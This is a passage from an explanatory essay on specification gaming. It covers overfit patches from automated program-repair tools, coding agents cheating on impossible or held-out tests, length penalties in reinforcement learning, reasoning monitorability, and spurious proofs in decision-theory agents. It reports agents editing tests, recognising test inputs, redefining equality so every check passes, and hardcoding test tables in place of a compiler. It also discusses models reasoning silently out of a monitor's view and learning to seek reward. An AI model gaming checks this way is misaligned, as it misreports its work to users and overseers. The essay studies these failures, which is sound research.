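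Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It first tries forcing conditions to be true or false, then inserting a return command, then deleting statements. Kali found passing patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg.

GenProg scored patches mainly by how many tests they passed. It did not look for small edits first, though a deletion is about the smallest edit possible. Most of these bugs had only one failing test, so the score gave the search almost no guidance, and Qi and colleagues suggest that it easily became a random search. To see what stronger tests would do, they repaired the scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and ran GenProg again. It found 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests that ruled those out, it found none.

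The main reason seems to be that GenProg's search could rarely reach a correct patch. A later tool, SPR, had correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs among its candidates, and GenProg could have reached only 3 of those patches. In the notation of the crossover argument, there was usually no m to compare with d, so no search order would have helped.

In an often-told story about GenProg, the tool had to repair a faulty sorting program, and the tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order. The evolved repair always returned an empty list, which passes because it has no numbers out of order. Douglas Lenat reported a similar result with Eurisko, his discovery program of the early 1980s. Eurisko used heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding new ideas, and rated each by the worth of the discoveries credited to it. One heuristic rose almost to the top rating by adding its own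 name to other heuristics' discoveries. Both programs found a loophole in how results were scored, but neither story includes the comparison needed to show that length or search order was the cause.

### Same patches, different order

*An Analysis of the Search Spaces* (Long and Rinard, 2016) compares two tools, SPR and Prophet, that consider the same patches in different orders. SPR follows hand-written rules, such as trying changes to conditions first. Prophet ranks patches with a statistical model of successful patches by human programmers. Long and Rinard ran both tools on 69 of the 105 bugs, leaving out the other 36 because they were actually deliberate changes to a program's features.

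SPR and Prophet searched the same set of candidate patches, which contained a correct patch for 19 of the bugs. The first patch to pass the tests was correct for 11 of those bugs with SPR and for 15 with Prophet. The tests were also the same, so the difference comes from the search order. But Prophet did better by favoring patches that resemble human ones, and neither tool sorts its patches by length.

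Search order matters so much because wrong patches that pass the tests are far more common than correct ones. With twelve hours per bug, Prophet found 2,564 passing patches for bugs outside PHP, of which 7 were correct. PHP has 8,471 tests, more than ten times as many as almost any of the other programs. For its bugs, Prophet found 285 passing patches, of which 18 were correct.

Long and Rinard also considered a hypothetical developer who reads up to ten passing patches for each bug. Outside PHP, this developer would find a correct patch for five bugs when reading in Prophet's order, and for about two when reading the same patches in random order. For PHP the figures are 11 and 10.4, so search order makes little difference when the test suite is strong.

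Prophet did worse when it had more candidate patches to search. The largest set contained correct patches for 24 bugs instead of 19, but the number of bugs for which Prophet found a correct patch first fell from 15 to 6. For 11 of the other 18 bugs, a wrong patch passed the tests first, and for 7 the time ran out. Padhi and colleagues found the same effect with richer grammars, except that a repair tool has no oracle to reject the wrong program after it passes.

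### Tests the tool never saw

If nobody has a full specification, a second test suite can stand in for one. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues used six small assignments from an introductory programming course. Each had one set of tests written by the instructor and another generated by a tool to cover every branch of a correct solution. They ran GenProg and a second tool, TrpAutoRepair, on 778 buggy student programs, using the instructor's tests to check candidate patches, and then ran the resulting patches on the generated tests.

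By construction, every patch passed all the tests its tool had used, but the median patch passed 75% of the held-out tests. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were more likely to break something than to fix something. The students' own final versions also failed some held-out tests, and the difference between their results and the tools' was not statistically significant.

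Smith and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of patch size. After GenProg finds a patch, it removes every edit the patch doesn't need to pass the tests. They compared patches before and after this trimming and found no significant difference in how many held-out tests they passed, although a smaller patch might be expected to be less likely to contain special treatment for particular tests. This is evidence only about trimming a patch that the search has already found. A search that tried small patches first might find different ones.

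They also describe a program that should return the median of three numbers. GenProg used the generated tests to repair it, and one of its patches made the program return the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. Only one of the six tests, with the numbers 2, 0 and 1, has a second number smaller than the first, and there the third number is the median. For 6, 2 and 8, the patched program returns 8 instead of 6. The patch passed all six generated tests but failed two of the instructor's seven tests, while the unrepaired program had failed one.

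With a different random seed, GenProg repaired the same program by adding one line at the end that returns the third number if neither of the others has qualified. This patch is correct for every input and is also the simpler edit, so a preference for small patches would have helped here. The random order of the search determined which patch GenProg returned.

Other tools derive a patch from logical constraints instead of trying edits one after another. Le, Thung and colleagues studied such tools on the same student programs and another collection, and found that the tools' patches overfit too.

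### Coding agents that pass impossible tests

Language-model agents now write and repair programs in much the same way, by editing code until the tests pass. How often they cheat is hard to measure, because a program that passes may be honest work. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) solved this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by taking tasks from two existing benchmarks and changing the tests to contradict the written instructions, so that no honest solution could pass. For example, where the instructions imply that the answer is 2, the altered test expects 3. They told the agents to follow the written instructions and to stop and report any faulty test, so every pass counts as cheating.

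OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks based on SWE-bench, which uses real projects with many files, when the tests were altered to include one wrong expected value. It passed 2.9% of short, self-contained problems altered the same way. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test input, counted how often the test had called a function, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true.

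These rates measure how often an agent uses a loophole when nothing else will pass. They don't show that it would choose the loophole over an honest solution within its reach, as LongCat's prover did on at least 188 theorems. On the short problems, with tests that contradicted each other, rewording the instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. The tasks and the passing programs were the same under both wordings, so the length of the cheats cannot explain the drop.

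Letting agents flag a task for human attention and stop also reduced cheating. GPT-5's cheating rate on the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also made the agents worse at the original, solvable tasks.

Newer models still cheat under some conditions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test and a rule against cheating to pass it. Among agents running gpt-5.6-luna, 7% broke the rule when working alone. When Vaid also told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams who were not told this. After seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it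 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see such a cheat.

Vaid considers two explanations: the label acts as permission, and the teammate's code shows a method that works. Both probably contribute. When agents working alone saw a working cheat that nobody had endorsed, the number that cheated rose from 4 to 12 out of 60. Labelling a teammate's cheat as rejected reduced copying but did not stop it. Under either explanation, the agent's surroundings made a cheat more likely, and an accepted label does not make one harder to write.

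*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) instead builds loopholes into an agent's environment, so that a program can determine with certainty whether the agent has used one. Unlike an impossible test, a planted loophole can exist alongside an honest solution, so the agent can choose between them.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) also uses held-out tests, but for much larger programs. Its 30 tasks range from a program that reads a simple data format, at about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them. Every agent scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but the gap between visible and held-out scores grew with the size of the reference program, a version known to pass all the tests. The 90th-percentile gap widened by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase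 in lines.

The crossover argument predicts this, since the intended program gets longer while the number of visible tests stays about the same. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, but some of it is surely ordinary error. An agent that honestly tries to build a database but gets the interaction between two features wrong also fails held-out tests. The weaker models had larger gaps, which incompetence explains at least as well as cheating does.

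Search strategy had no consistent effect. Zhao and colleagues paired each agent with three strategies for deciding which version of the code to improve next. With OpenAI's Codex, always keeping the version with the best visible score produced the largest gap. With another agent, OpenCode, that strategy did better on the held-out tests than a branching search. With Claude Code, the gap was between 43 and 48 points for all three strategies.

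One of the programs was certainly a cheat. An agent wrote 2,900 lines built around a table of the test inputs instead of a compiler, which translates source code into instructions for a machine. That is long for a degenerate program, but a table stays shorter than a real solution until there are many tests. At fifty lines per test, it would take 390 tests to reach 19,500 lines, the length of the average reference program, and the average task has only 59 visible tests.

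## Length penalties on language-model reasoning

The search order of program synthesisers favours short programs. Developers of language models often build the same preference into training by reducing the reward for every token the model writes. A language model's justification is a written chain of reasoning, and the checker usually tests only the final answer.

### Why developers charge for length

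A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, which helps on hard problems but wastes time and computing power on easy ones. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025) complain in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 takes several seconds and many tokens to answer "3 + 4 = ?". In another of their examples, two friends need $200 and have earned $83 and $91. The original model adds the earnings, subtracts the total from $200 and gets $26, then repeats both steps in its answer, using 265 tokens. A model trained with a length penalty gives both steps once, in 54 tokens.

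Such training is usually a form of reinforcement learning. In the standard method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers to each problem and the checker gives each a reward. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. RLOO, a similar method, subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

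Models trained this way tend to become wordy, and GRPO itself may be part of the cause. It divides each answer's contribution to the training objective by the answer's length, so a long wrong answer is penalized less per token than a short one.

The most common remedy, as Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Think Dense, Not Long*, is a linear penalty:

reward = 1 − γL if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise,

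where L is the number of tokens and γ is the price of one token. The simpler formula c − λL also charged wrong answers for their length. This one does not, but a correct answer of more than 1/γ tokens still earns less than a wrong one. At γ = 0.0002 the limit is 5,000 tokens. DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small model that Peng and colleagues tested, averaged 8,301 tokens per answer on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). A correct answer of that length would score −0.66.

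### The price at which a shortcut wins

Suppose an honest method takes 4,000 tokens and is right 90% of the time, while a shortcut takes 200 tokens and is right 60% of the time. If a correct answer of L tokens gets a reward of 1 − γL, where γ is the penalty per token, and a wrong answer gets 0, then a method that is right with probability p gets an average reward of p(1 − γL).

| γ | Honest method | Shortcut |
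|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18 | 0.6 × 0.96 = 0.576 |
| 0.00005 | 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72 | 0.6 × 0.99 = 0.594 |

The two methods earn the same when

γ = (0.9 − 0.6) / (0.9 × 4,000 − 0.6 × 200) = 0.3 / 3,480,

or about 0.000086. Above that price, training favours the shortcut.

In shortest-first search, a loophole wins if it is one symbol shorter, but under a length penalty it also has to be right often enough. The crossover therefore depends on how much accuracy the shortcut gives up and how many tokens it saves. On an easier problem, the honest method might take 1,000 tokens and be right 99% of the time, while the shortcut still takes 200 tokens and is right 95% of the time. The crossover is then 0.04/800, or 0.00005, so a developer who sets γ at 0.00006 gets the honest method on the hard problem and the shortcut on the easier one.

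That may be what the developer wants, since a 200-token method that recalls the right formula is good mathematics. But a method of the same length that guesses from the wording of the question is degenerate, and it earns the same reward if it is right as often.

### Adjusting the price

Since a fixed γ suits only some problems, developers have tried rewards that adapt. One variant, which Ling and colleagues attribute to Arora and Zanette, compares an answer's length with the rest of its group. A correct answer earns 1 − α × s(z), where z is the number of standard deviations by which its length exceeds the group's average, s is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and α sets the penalty's strength. If half the answers in a group take 4,000 tokens and half take 200, z is 1 for the long answers and −1 for the short ones, so s(z) is 0.73 for the long answers and 0.27 for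 the short ones. The shortcut then earns more on average only if α is above about 0.6. The threshold would be the same if the honest method took 40,000 tokens, because only relative length counts.

Ling and colleagues object that when all the correct answers to a hard problem run to between 7,000 and 10,000 tokens, the formula penalises the longer ones about as heavily as it would if the range were 300 to 600. They instead give a correct answer a reward of 1 + α/√L, where L is its length in tokens. With α = 4, an answer of 300 tokens earns 0.068 more than one of 600, but an answer of 7,000 earns only 0.008 more than one of 10,000. In the example, the honest method now earns 0.96 on average and the shortcut 0.77. Although a correct answer of any length earns more than 1, the shortcut still earns more on average than the honest method once α exceeds about 10.6.

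Peng and colleagues compare a correct answer's length only with those of the other correct answers in its group. To adjust for difficulty, they multiply the result by the group's pass rate, the share of its answers that are correct. If two answers in eight are correct, length counts for a quarter of what it would if all eight were. A strength parameter β multiplies the whole term. In a large group split evenly between the two methods, the shortcut wins only if β is above about 1.2.

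### Why a plain penalty costs accuracy

Peng and colleagues designed their variant to fix two faults they found in the linear penalty. They call the first the dilution of the length baseline. Suppose γ is 0.0001 and two of eight answers are correct, one with 3,000 tokens and the other with 5,000. Their rewards are 0.7 and 0.5, the other six get 0, and the average is 0.15. Before GRPO's division, the correct answers have advantages of 0.55 and 0.35, whereas each would have 0.75 without a penalty.

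The 3,000-token answer is the shorter of the two correct answers, but it still loses 0.2. In effect, the formula penalizes tokens beyond the average length of correct answers times the pass rate. Here that threshold is 4,000 × 0.25 = 1,000 tokens, so this answer is 2,000 over. Comparing lengths only among correct answers would have raised its advantage to 0.85 and cut the other's to 0.65.

The two correct answers' advantages differ by 0.2 under either baseline, so the dilution doesn't change how strongly training prefers the shorter one. It does weaken the preference for correct answers over wrong ones. A correct answer's advantage exceeds a wrong one's by an average of only 0.6 with the diluted baseline, compared with 1 without a penalty.

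The second fault is that the penalty does not match the difficulty of the problem. Peng and colleagues argue that a fixed γ discourages necessary reasoning on hard problems and is often too lenient on easy ones. Their results for DeepScaleR-1.5B fit the first claim better than the second. The table gives accuracy and average tokens after training with no penalty, with the linear penalty and with their variant.

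| Benchmark | No penalty | Linear penalty | Peng and colleagues' variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 87.2%, 1,424 | 77.2%, 224 | 86.9%, 672 |
| MATH500 (harder) | 89.5%, 2,843 | 89.1%, 2,036 | 88.8%, 2,082 |
| AMC23 (competition) | 82.3%, 4,468 | 79.4%, 3,226 | 83.2%, 3,515 |
| AIME25 (hard competition) | 30.8%, 7,994 | 27.5%, 6,437 | 29.8%, 6,109 |

The linear penalty removed 84% of the tokens on the easiest benchmark, compared with 19% on the hardest, and lowered accuracy on the easiest by ten percentage points. A second small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, lost nine points on GSM8K.

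GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues leave out of their derivation, probably explains much of this. When every answer in a group is correct, the rewards differ only because the lengths do. Both the differences and their standard deviation are proportional to γ, so γ cancels out. Easy problems therefore push the model toward short answers just as strongly when γ is small, until it starts to get them wrong. The training problems all came from the AMC and AIME competitions, so errors on grade-school problems never reduced the model's reward. The comparison is imperfect because the unpenalised models used RLOO and the linear penalty used GRPO.

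Length alone doesn't explain the loss in accuracy. Across the four benchmarks, DeepScaleR's accuracy was 68.3% with the linear penalty and 72.2% with the variant, though its average length was nearly the same, at 2,981 and 3,095 tokens. The variant's 2.3-point lead on AIME25 means little by itself, since it amounts to less than one of the exam's 30 problems.

### Cutting length and keeping accuracy

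Ling and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,200 grade-school questions from GSM8K and tested it on harder problems too. Training cut its token use on GSM8K from 1,629 to 218, while its accuracy fell from 92.6% to 90.1%. On MATH500 it used fewer than half the tokens and lost 1.1 points. On AIME 2024 it used 29% fewer tokens and gained one point, or about a third of a problem. When they prompted the model to write as little as possible instead of training it, it used 619 tokens on GSM8K and its accuracy fell to 87.7%.

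Their smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved on all three benchmarks. On GSM8K it rose from 76.5% to 86.3% while its answers shrank from 720 tokens to 411. It would be a mistake to credit brevity with the gain, because Ling and colleagues report no version trained without a penalty. Peng and colleagues did train the same model without one, and its GSM8K score rose from 81.2% to 85.1% while its answers got longer. (The two groups' starting scores differ, so their test conditions must have differed as well.)

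Neither experiment tests whether the penalised models guess more. Ling and colleagues' checker, for instance, requires only that the final answer match. DeepScaleR could have scored 77.2% on GSM8K by pattern-matching on the wording, by reasoning properly but no longer checking its arithmetic, or by doing some of each. Ling and colleagues' larger model scored 90.1% at almost the same length, so about 220 tokens can be enough for a proper solution to most of these problems. Telling guessing from terse reasoning would require changing the numbers in the problems or adding an irrelevant fact, then comparing the drop in accuracy with that of a control model trained without the penalty.

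### Short reasoning as evidence

Developers and users also read a model's reasoning to find out how it reached an answer. Shortened reasoning can still show this. In the example of the two friends, the 54-token version contains both steps, and a reader can check them faster than in the original. The penalty does harm when it removes a step that the answer depends on. Removing such a step leaves accuracy intact only if the model can carry out the step without writing it down.

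Models are getting much better at solving problems without written working. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties people rely on to tell what frontier models are doing are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems with no written working that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The best model AISI had tested before solved problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

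The ability to reason silently lowers the length penalty at which a model stops showing its work. Suppose the honest method again takes 4,000 tokens and gets 90% right, but the model can do nearly all of the same reasoning silently, writing 200 tokens and getting 88% right. The crossover falls from 0.000086 to about 0.000006, so almost any penalty favours the silent method. The answer may still be well founded, and if the task was only to get the answer, nothing degenerate has happened. But someone who wanted the reasoning as evidence won't find it in the 200 tokens.

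AISI's result measures what models can do without writing, not why they can do it, so it does not show that length penalties caused the change. Length alone also does not determine how informative reasoning is. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass each token through the same layers several times, which lets them do more work between written words. It raised the number of passes from four to eight and compared 32 combinations of task, model and test. Changes in the length of the reasoning had no significant correlation with changes in how much a monitor could learn from it (rank correlation 0.25). However, the lengths mostly stayed about the same, and a severe penalty might have effects that such small variations cannot reveal.

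Other parts of training can also make reasoning less informative. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds badly specified rewards to the suspected causes, which already included pressure from monitors, silent reasoning, and accidental grading of the reasoning. A length penalty grades the reasoning deliberately, but only by its token count.

### How a habit spreads in training

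Comparing expected rewards shows which method training favours, but not how fast that method takes over or whether it does so before training ends. Several recent works address this using ideas from population genetics, treating a model's habits like traits under selection.

In a simple version, each training step multiplies the odds that the model uses the shortcut by e^(0.1 × D), where D is the shortcut's average reward minus the honest method's. At γ = 0.0002, D is 0.396, and a shortcut that starts in 1% of answers reaches half of them in about 116 steps. Starting from 0.01% only doubles the time, though a shortcut that the model never tries can't spread. At γ = 0.0001, just above the crossover, D is 0.048, and the rise from 1% to half takes nearly a thousand steps.

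*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates the last point in a toy model. The reward depended only on an action's hidden quality, but some actions also had an unrewarded trait. The trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality, became less common when the correlation was negative, and did not change in frequency when no action displayed it. These changes closely matched the Price equation, which biologists use to describe selection. In the equation's simplest form, a trait's average changes in proportion to its covariance with reward. Under a length penalty, any trait that tends to accompany short correct answers could therefore spread, such as a habit of skipping the final check, even though checking is not part of the reward.

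The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies the same idea to real training runs. It uses how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning, and how much advantage it has under the reward, to predict how the behaviour will spread. The reward itself improves at a rate proportional to the standard deviation of rewards within a group. With one constant fitted on a single run, predicted and actual gains across 318 runs had a correlation of 0.79. Without a length penalty, learning stops once a model has mastered a problem, because all the answers earn 1 and the standard deviation is zero. A length penalty keeps the rewards unequal because the answers still differ in length, so training goes on shortening answers that were already right.

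*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research and co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a formal framework of this kind, called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework is meant to measure the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test claims about training that they have mostly argued in words. The team checked it on different training pipelines and models. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

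### Strategies that are cheap to learn

A reward-seeking model reasons about what will score well and acts on that reasoning. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking, since a model can do either without the other. For example, a model might consider writing the expected test outputs into its program but refrain because a grader might notice. That model is seeking reward without hacking it, and its program may be exactly what the user wanted.

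An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, explains why a variety of environments should favour reward-seeking. In each environment, the model being trained either reasons about reward or relies on a skill specific to that environment. Both approaches improve with practice, and practice in one environment partly carries over to others. In simulations, reward-seeking became more common as the number of environments grew, if it initially gave better results on average and carried over at least as well as the specific skills. The rarer it was at the start, the more environments it needed to prevail.

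At the opposite extreme, a model could memorise a table of good actions for every environment. Such a table grows with each new case, like the table of test inputs that one coding agent wrote in place of a compiler. With a general strategy the model has less to learn, but this is unrelated to how much it writes. Generality also does not make a strategy degenerate, since arithmetic probably generalises well too, as one commenter on *Physics of RL* observes.

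A length penalty may work against reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* treats reward-seeking as always advantageous for a capable enough model that can work out what the reward is, but sets length penalties aside. Suppose reasoning about the grader adds 300 tokens to the honest method's 4,000. At γ = 0.00005, reward-seeking then has to raise accuracy from 90% to about 91.7% to earn the same average reward as the honest method. The same commenter wanted the paper's model to include a penalty of this kind, arguing that reward-seeking should lose out if it is only an addition to a skill the language model needs anyway.

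The toy model's other assumptions are strong, as the essay admits. For example, it assumes that ordinary improvement at a task does not help a model perform better when it reasons about reward, which is hard to believe of real models. The evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that later reinforcement-learning checkpoints of o3 sided more with what they had been taught their grader wanted. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it. This is evidence against assuming that this kind of training automatically produces reward-seeking, though one failed replication on a different model does not refute the original result.

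### Loopholes that take long reasoning

Long reasoning is not always honest, and assuming that it is makes length penalties look worse. Finding a loophole can take a lot of reasoning. In another of Meinke's examples, a model identifies that it could write the expected outputs into its program, considers whether this would earn more reward, and concludes that it would. A long chain of reasoning can also rationalise an answer that the model reached in some other way, and checking only the answer does not reward an accurate account of how the model reached it.

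Suppose the earlier example also includes a loophole that takes 6,000 tokens to find and exploit and passes the checker 99% of the time. With no penalty, it earns 0.99 and the honest method earns 0.9. At γ = 0.00005, the loophole earns 0.693 and the honest method 0.72. The honest method earns more than both the long loophole and the 200-token shortcut when γ is between about 0.000038 and 0.000086. Below that range the long loophole earns the most, and above it the shortcut does.

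This protection may not last, because most of the 6,000 tokens are used to find the loophole, and a model that learned it in training doesn't have to search for it again. If using the loophole takes only 500 tokens, it earns 0.965 at γ = 0.00005. The length penalty, which had discouraged the model from finding the loophole, would then increase the loophole's lead over the honest method.

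## Agents that act on the first proof they find

When a program searches for proofs about its own actions, what it does next depends on which proofs it finds. The conclusion of a degenerate proof may then be true only because the program acted on the proof. This can't happen when a prover returns a vacuous theorem about primes, because the prover's output has no effect on the primes.

### A program that reasons about itself

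Vladimir Slepnev described such an agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). His setup has two programs, a world U and an agent A. U runs A, which returns an action, and then U returns a payoff. Both programs are deterministic, and A has the source code of both. (A program can contain a description of its own code through a trick called quining.) A searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if A() = a, then U() = u". When the search ends, A returns the action for which it has proved the highest u.

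The design comes from work on problems in which something predicts what the agent will do. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000 in one box, and puts $1,000,000 in a second box only if it predicts that the agent will leave the first. Slepnev writes this as a world that runs the agent, A, twice, once to fill the boxes and once to determine which boxes it takes. A can easily prove that taking only the second box pays $1,000,000 and that taking both pays $1,000, so it takes only the second.

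Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, use a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Causal decision theory, the standard academic account, treats the other program's choice as fixed. If the other cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields an expected 2p and defecting yields 2p + 1, so both programs defect and get 1. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, evaluates each output by what follows if the decision algorithm gives that output wherever it runs. Both programs then cooperate and get 2. Proof search suits UDT because a proof about an algorithm's output applies to every copy of the algorithm, so the agent doesn't need to be told where the copies are.

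A returns only one action, so every conditional about its other actions is vacuously true, whatever payoff it states. Slepnev argues that these conditionals do no harm as long as the search runs to the end and the length limit leaves room for the intended proofs, which work out what U does with each action. The agent makes the first half of the winning statement true by acting on it. If everything PA proves is true, the agent then receives the u it proved, which is at least as high as any payoff in the intended proofs.

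An agent that stops early loses this protection. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev complains that the length limit is an arbitrary number that nothing in the world program determines. But an agent that searches without a limit and stops when it has an answer may find a "silly" conditional before a serious one.

### Löb's theorem

The reason such an agent might find a silly conditional is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. For any sentence P,

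if PA proves "if PA proves P, then P", then PA proves P.

Löb's theorem shows that PA can prove "if PA proves P, then P" only for sentences P that it already proves, even though the statement only expresses confidence in PA's own proofs. When P is 0 = 1, this statement is equivalent to PA's consistency, so if PA could prove its own consistency, it would also prove 0 = 1. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that this special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

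Gödel's theorem also gives a short proof of Löb's:

1. Suppose PA proves "if PA proves P, then P". Then PA with not-P as an extra axiom proves that PA does not prove P.
2. If PA does not prove P, adding not-P to PA creates no contradiction. The extended theory can follow this reasoning, so it proves its own consistency.
3. By Gödel's theorem, only a contradictory theory can do that. PA therefore contradicts not-P, which means that PA proves P.

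Löb's theorem matters for agents because some sentences would become true if someone found a proof of them. If PA can prove that a sentence has this property, then by Löb's theorem PA also proves the sentence itself.

### Five dollars or ten

The standard example is the five-and-ten problem. An agent, A, can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a version in which a function, U, returns the amount that A takes. A spends a fixed time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of such a statement with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

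Let P be the statement "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". It looks plainly false, since U pays 10 to an agent that takes 10. The argument that A nevertheless proves it goes as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves P.
2. Then A finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, A takes the $5.
3. U therefore returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. A does not take the $10, so the second half is vacuously true.
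5. Both halves are true, so P is true.
6. Steps 1 to 5 use only the source code of A and U, which PA can describe. PA therefore proves "if PA proves P, then P".
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
8. A finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing. The proof is correct because the agent does not take the $10, which makes the conditional vacuously true. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof.

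Step 2 is the weakest. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that a statement can be provable without being the first that the agent proves. If the agent stops at any proof that favours one bill over the other, it might find a proof in favour of the $10 first, and P would be false. PA cannot rule this out on the grounds that its proofs never conflict, because it cannot prove its own consistency. If the agent instead ignores every proof except those in favour of the $5, its choice of the $5 is unsurprising.

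Demski and Garrabrant's agent is close to the second kind. It takes the $10 by default, so only a proof that favours the $5 can change what it does, and step 2 therefore holds if the search is long enough. They admit they "slightly cheated" by choosing this default.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, locates the gap more exactly. His agent looks for the consequences of each action separately and then compares them. He marks two of the nine lines in his derivation, which go from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds that proof". These lines require the agent to know a good deal about its search order, for instance that a proof of "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" would come before a proof of any other payoff for the $10. If the marked lines were always valid, one could swap the two bills and also prove that the agent takes the $10, so PA would be inconsistent.

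One reply to the objection treats the five-and-ten problem as a test for decision algorithms: imagine the agent taking the $5, then ask what reasoning could have led it there. According to the reply, the breakdown is not inevitable, and an algorithm often has to be altered before the test applies to it. This is fair, because the argument shows that correct proofs can lead a money-maximising agent to take the smaller bill, but showing that they do requires a separate argument for each design.

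### Proofs that the agent makes true

In an ordinary vacuous proof, the hypothesis is impossible before anyone looks for a proof, as in the exercise about primes of the form 4k. Soares and Fallenstein give an example about actions. Their program always returns Low, and the other actions are Med, which pays 2, and High, which pays 3. They apply a proof-based version of UDT to this program. It tries payoffs from the highest down and returns the first action that it finds a proof will achieve the payoff. PA proves that the program never returns Med, so by explosion it also proves that returning Med would pay 3. If the procedure checks Med before High, it wrongly picks Med as the best action. This is still an ordinary vacuous proof, because the program's behaviour is fixed.

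In the five-and-ten problem, the hypothesis "A takes the $10" is impossible only because A acts on the proof. If A ignored the proof and took the $10, U would equal 10 and P would be false, so a sound theory could not prove P about such an agent. Whether the loophole exists therefore depends on what the agent does with proofs.

The defences from earlier sections don't help much here, because every step of the proof is valid, the axioms are consistent, and the formal statement is true. The problem is that "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" does not express what the designer wanted to know, which is what the agent would get if it took the $10. Similarly, Quine's conditional about the unstruck match does not express what striking it would do. This is a kind of misformalization, but it is hard to fix because there is no agreed formal account of what would happen if a deterministic program returned something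 it does not return.

Experience doesn't correct the error either. An agent that wrongly expects to get nothing for taking the $10 never takes it, so it never observes the payoff. Demski and Garrabrant point out that spurious conditionals can keep an agent from getting the feedback that would reveal the error.

### A searcher that accepts only one conclusion

Benja Fallenstein had pointed out that spurious proofs could mislead UDT agents, and others had asked for a formal example. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) gives a construction in which the agent certainly fails. It separates the agent from the procedure that finds its proofs.

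He first considered an agent A(P) that receives a proof P about what A(P) should do. This doesn't work, because P would have to contain a description of itself and would be longer than itself. He therefore has a program Q produce the proof. The proof can then refer to Q by its code, which is short, however long Q's output is. The three programs are:

- **The world U** returns 5 if A(Q()) = 1, and 10 otherwise.
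- **The agent A** takes a proof as input and checks it. If it is a valid proof that some action a is best, A returns a. Otherwise A decides in some other way. "Action a is best" here means that for some payoff u, U() = u if A(Q()) = a, and U() is at most u if A(Q()) is anything else.
- **The searcher Q** goes through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of one particular statement, X, and returns that proof. X is the statement that action 1 is best and pays 5: "if A(Q()) = 1 then U() = 5, and if A(Q()) is not 1 then U() is at most 5".

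PA proves X, even though X looks false because action 2 yields 10. To see why, suppose that X has a proof. Q tries every proof and rejects all those of other statements, so it eventually returns a proof of X. A checks it, finds it valid and returns 1. U then returns 5, which makes the first half of X true, and the second half is vacuously true. PA can carry out this reasoning from the programs' code, so it proves "if PA proves X, then X". By Löb's theorem, PA proves X. Q therefore finds a proof, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 5.

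The objection about finding another proof first does not apply here, because Q discards the intended proof, which shows that action 2 is best, and keeps searching for a proof of X. X is true of an agent that takes action 1, so the proof system has not proved anything false.

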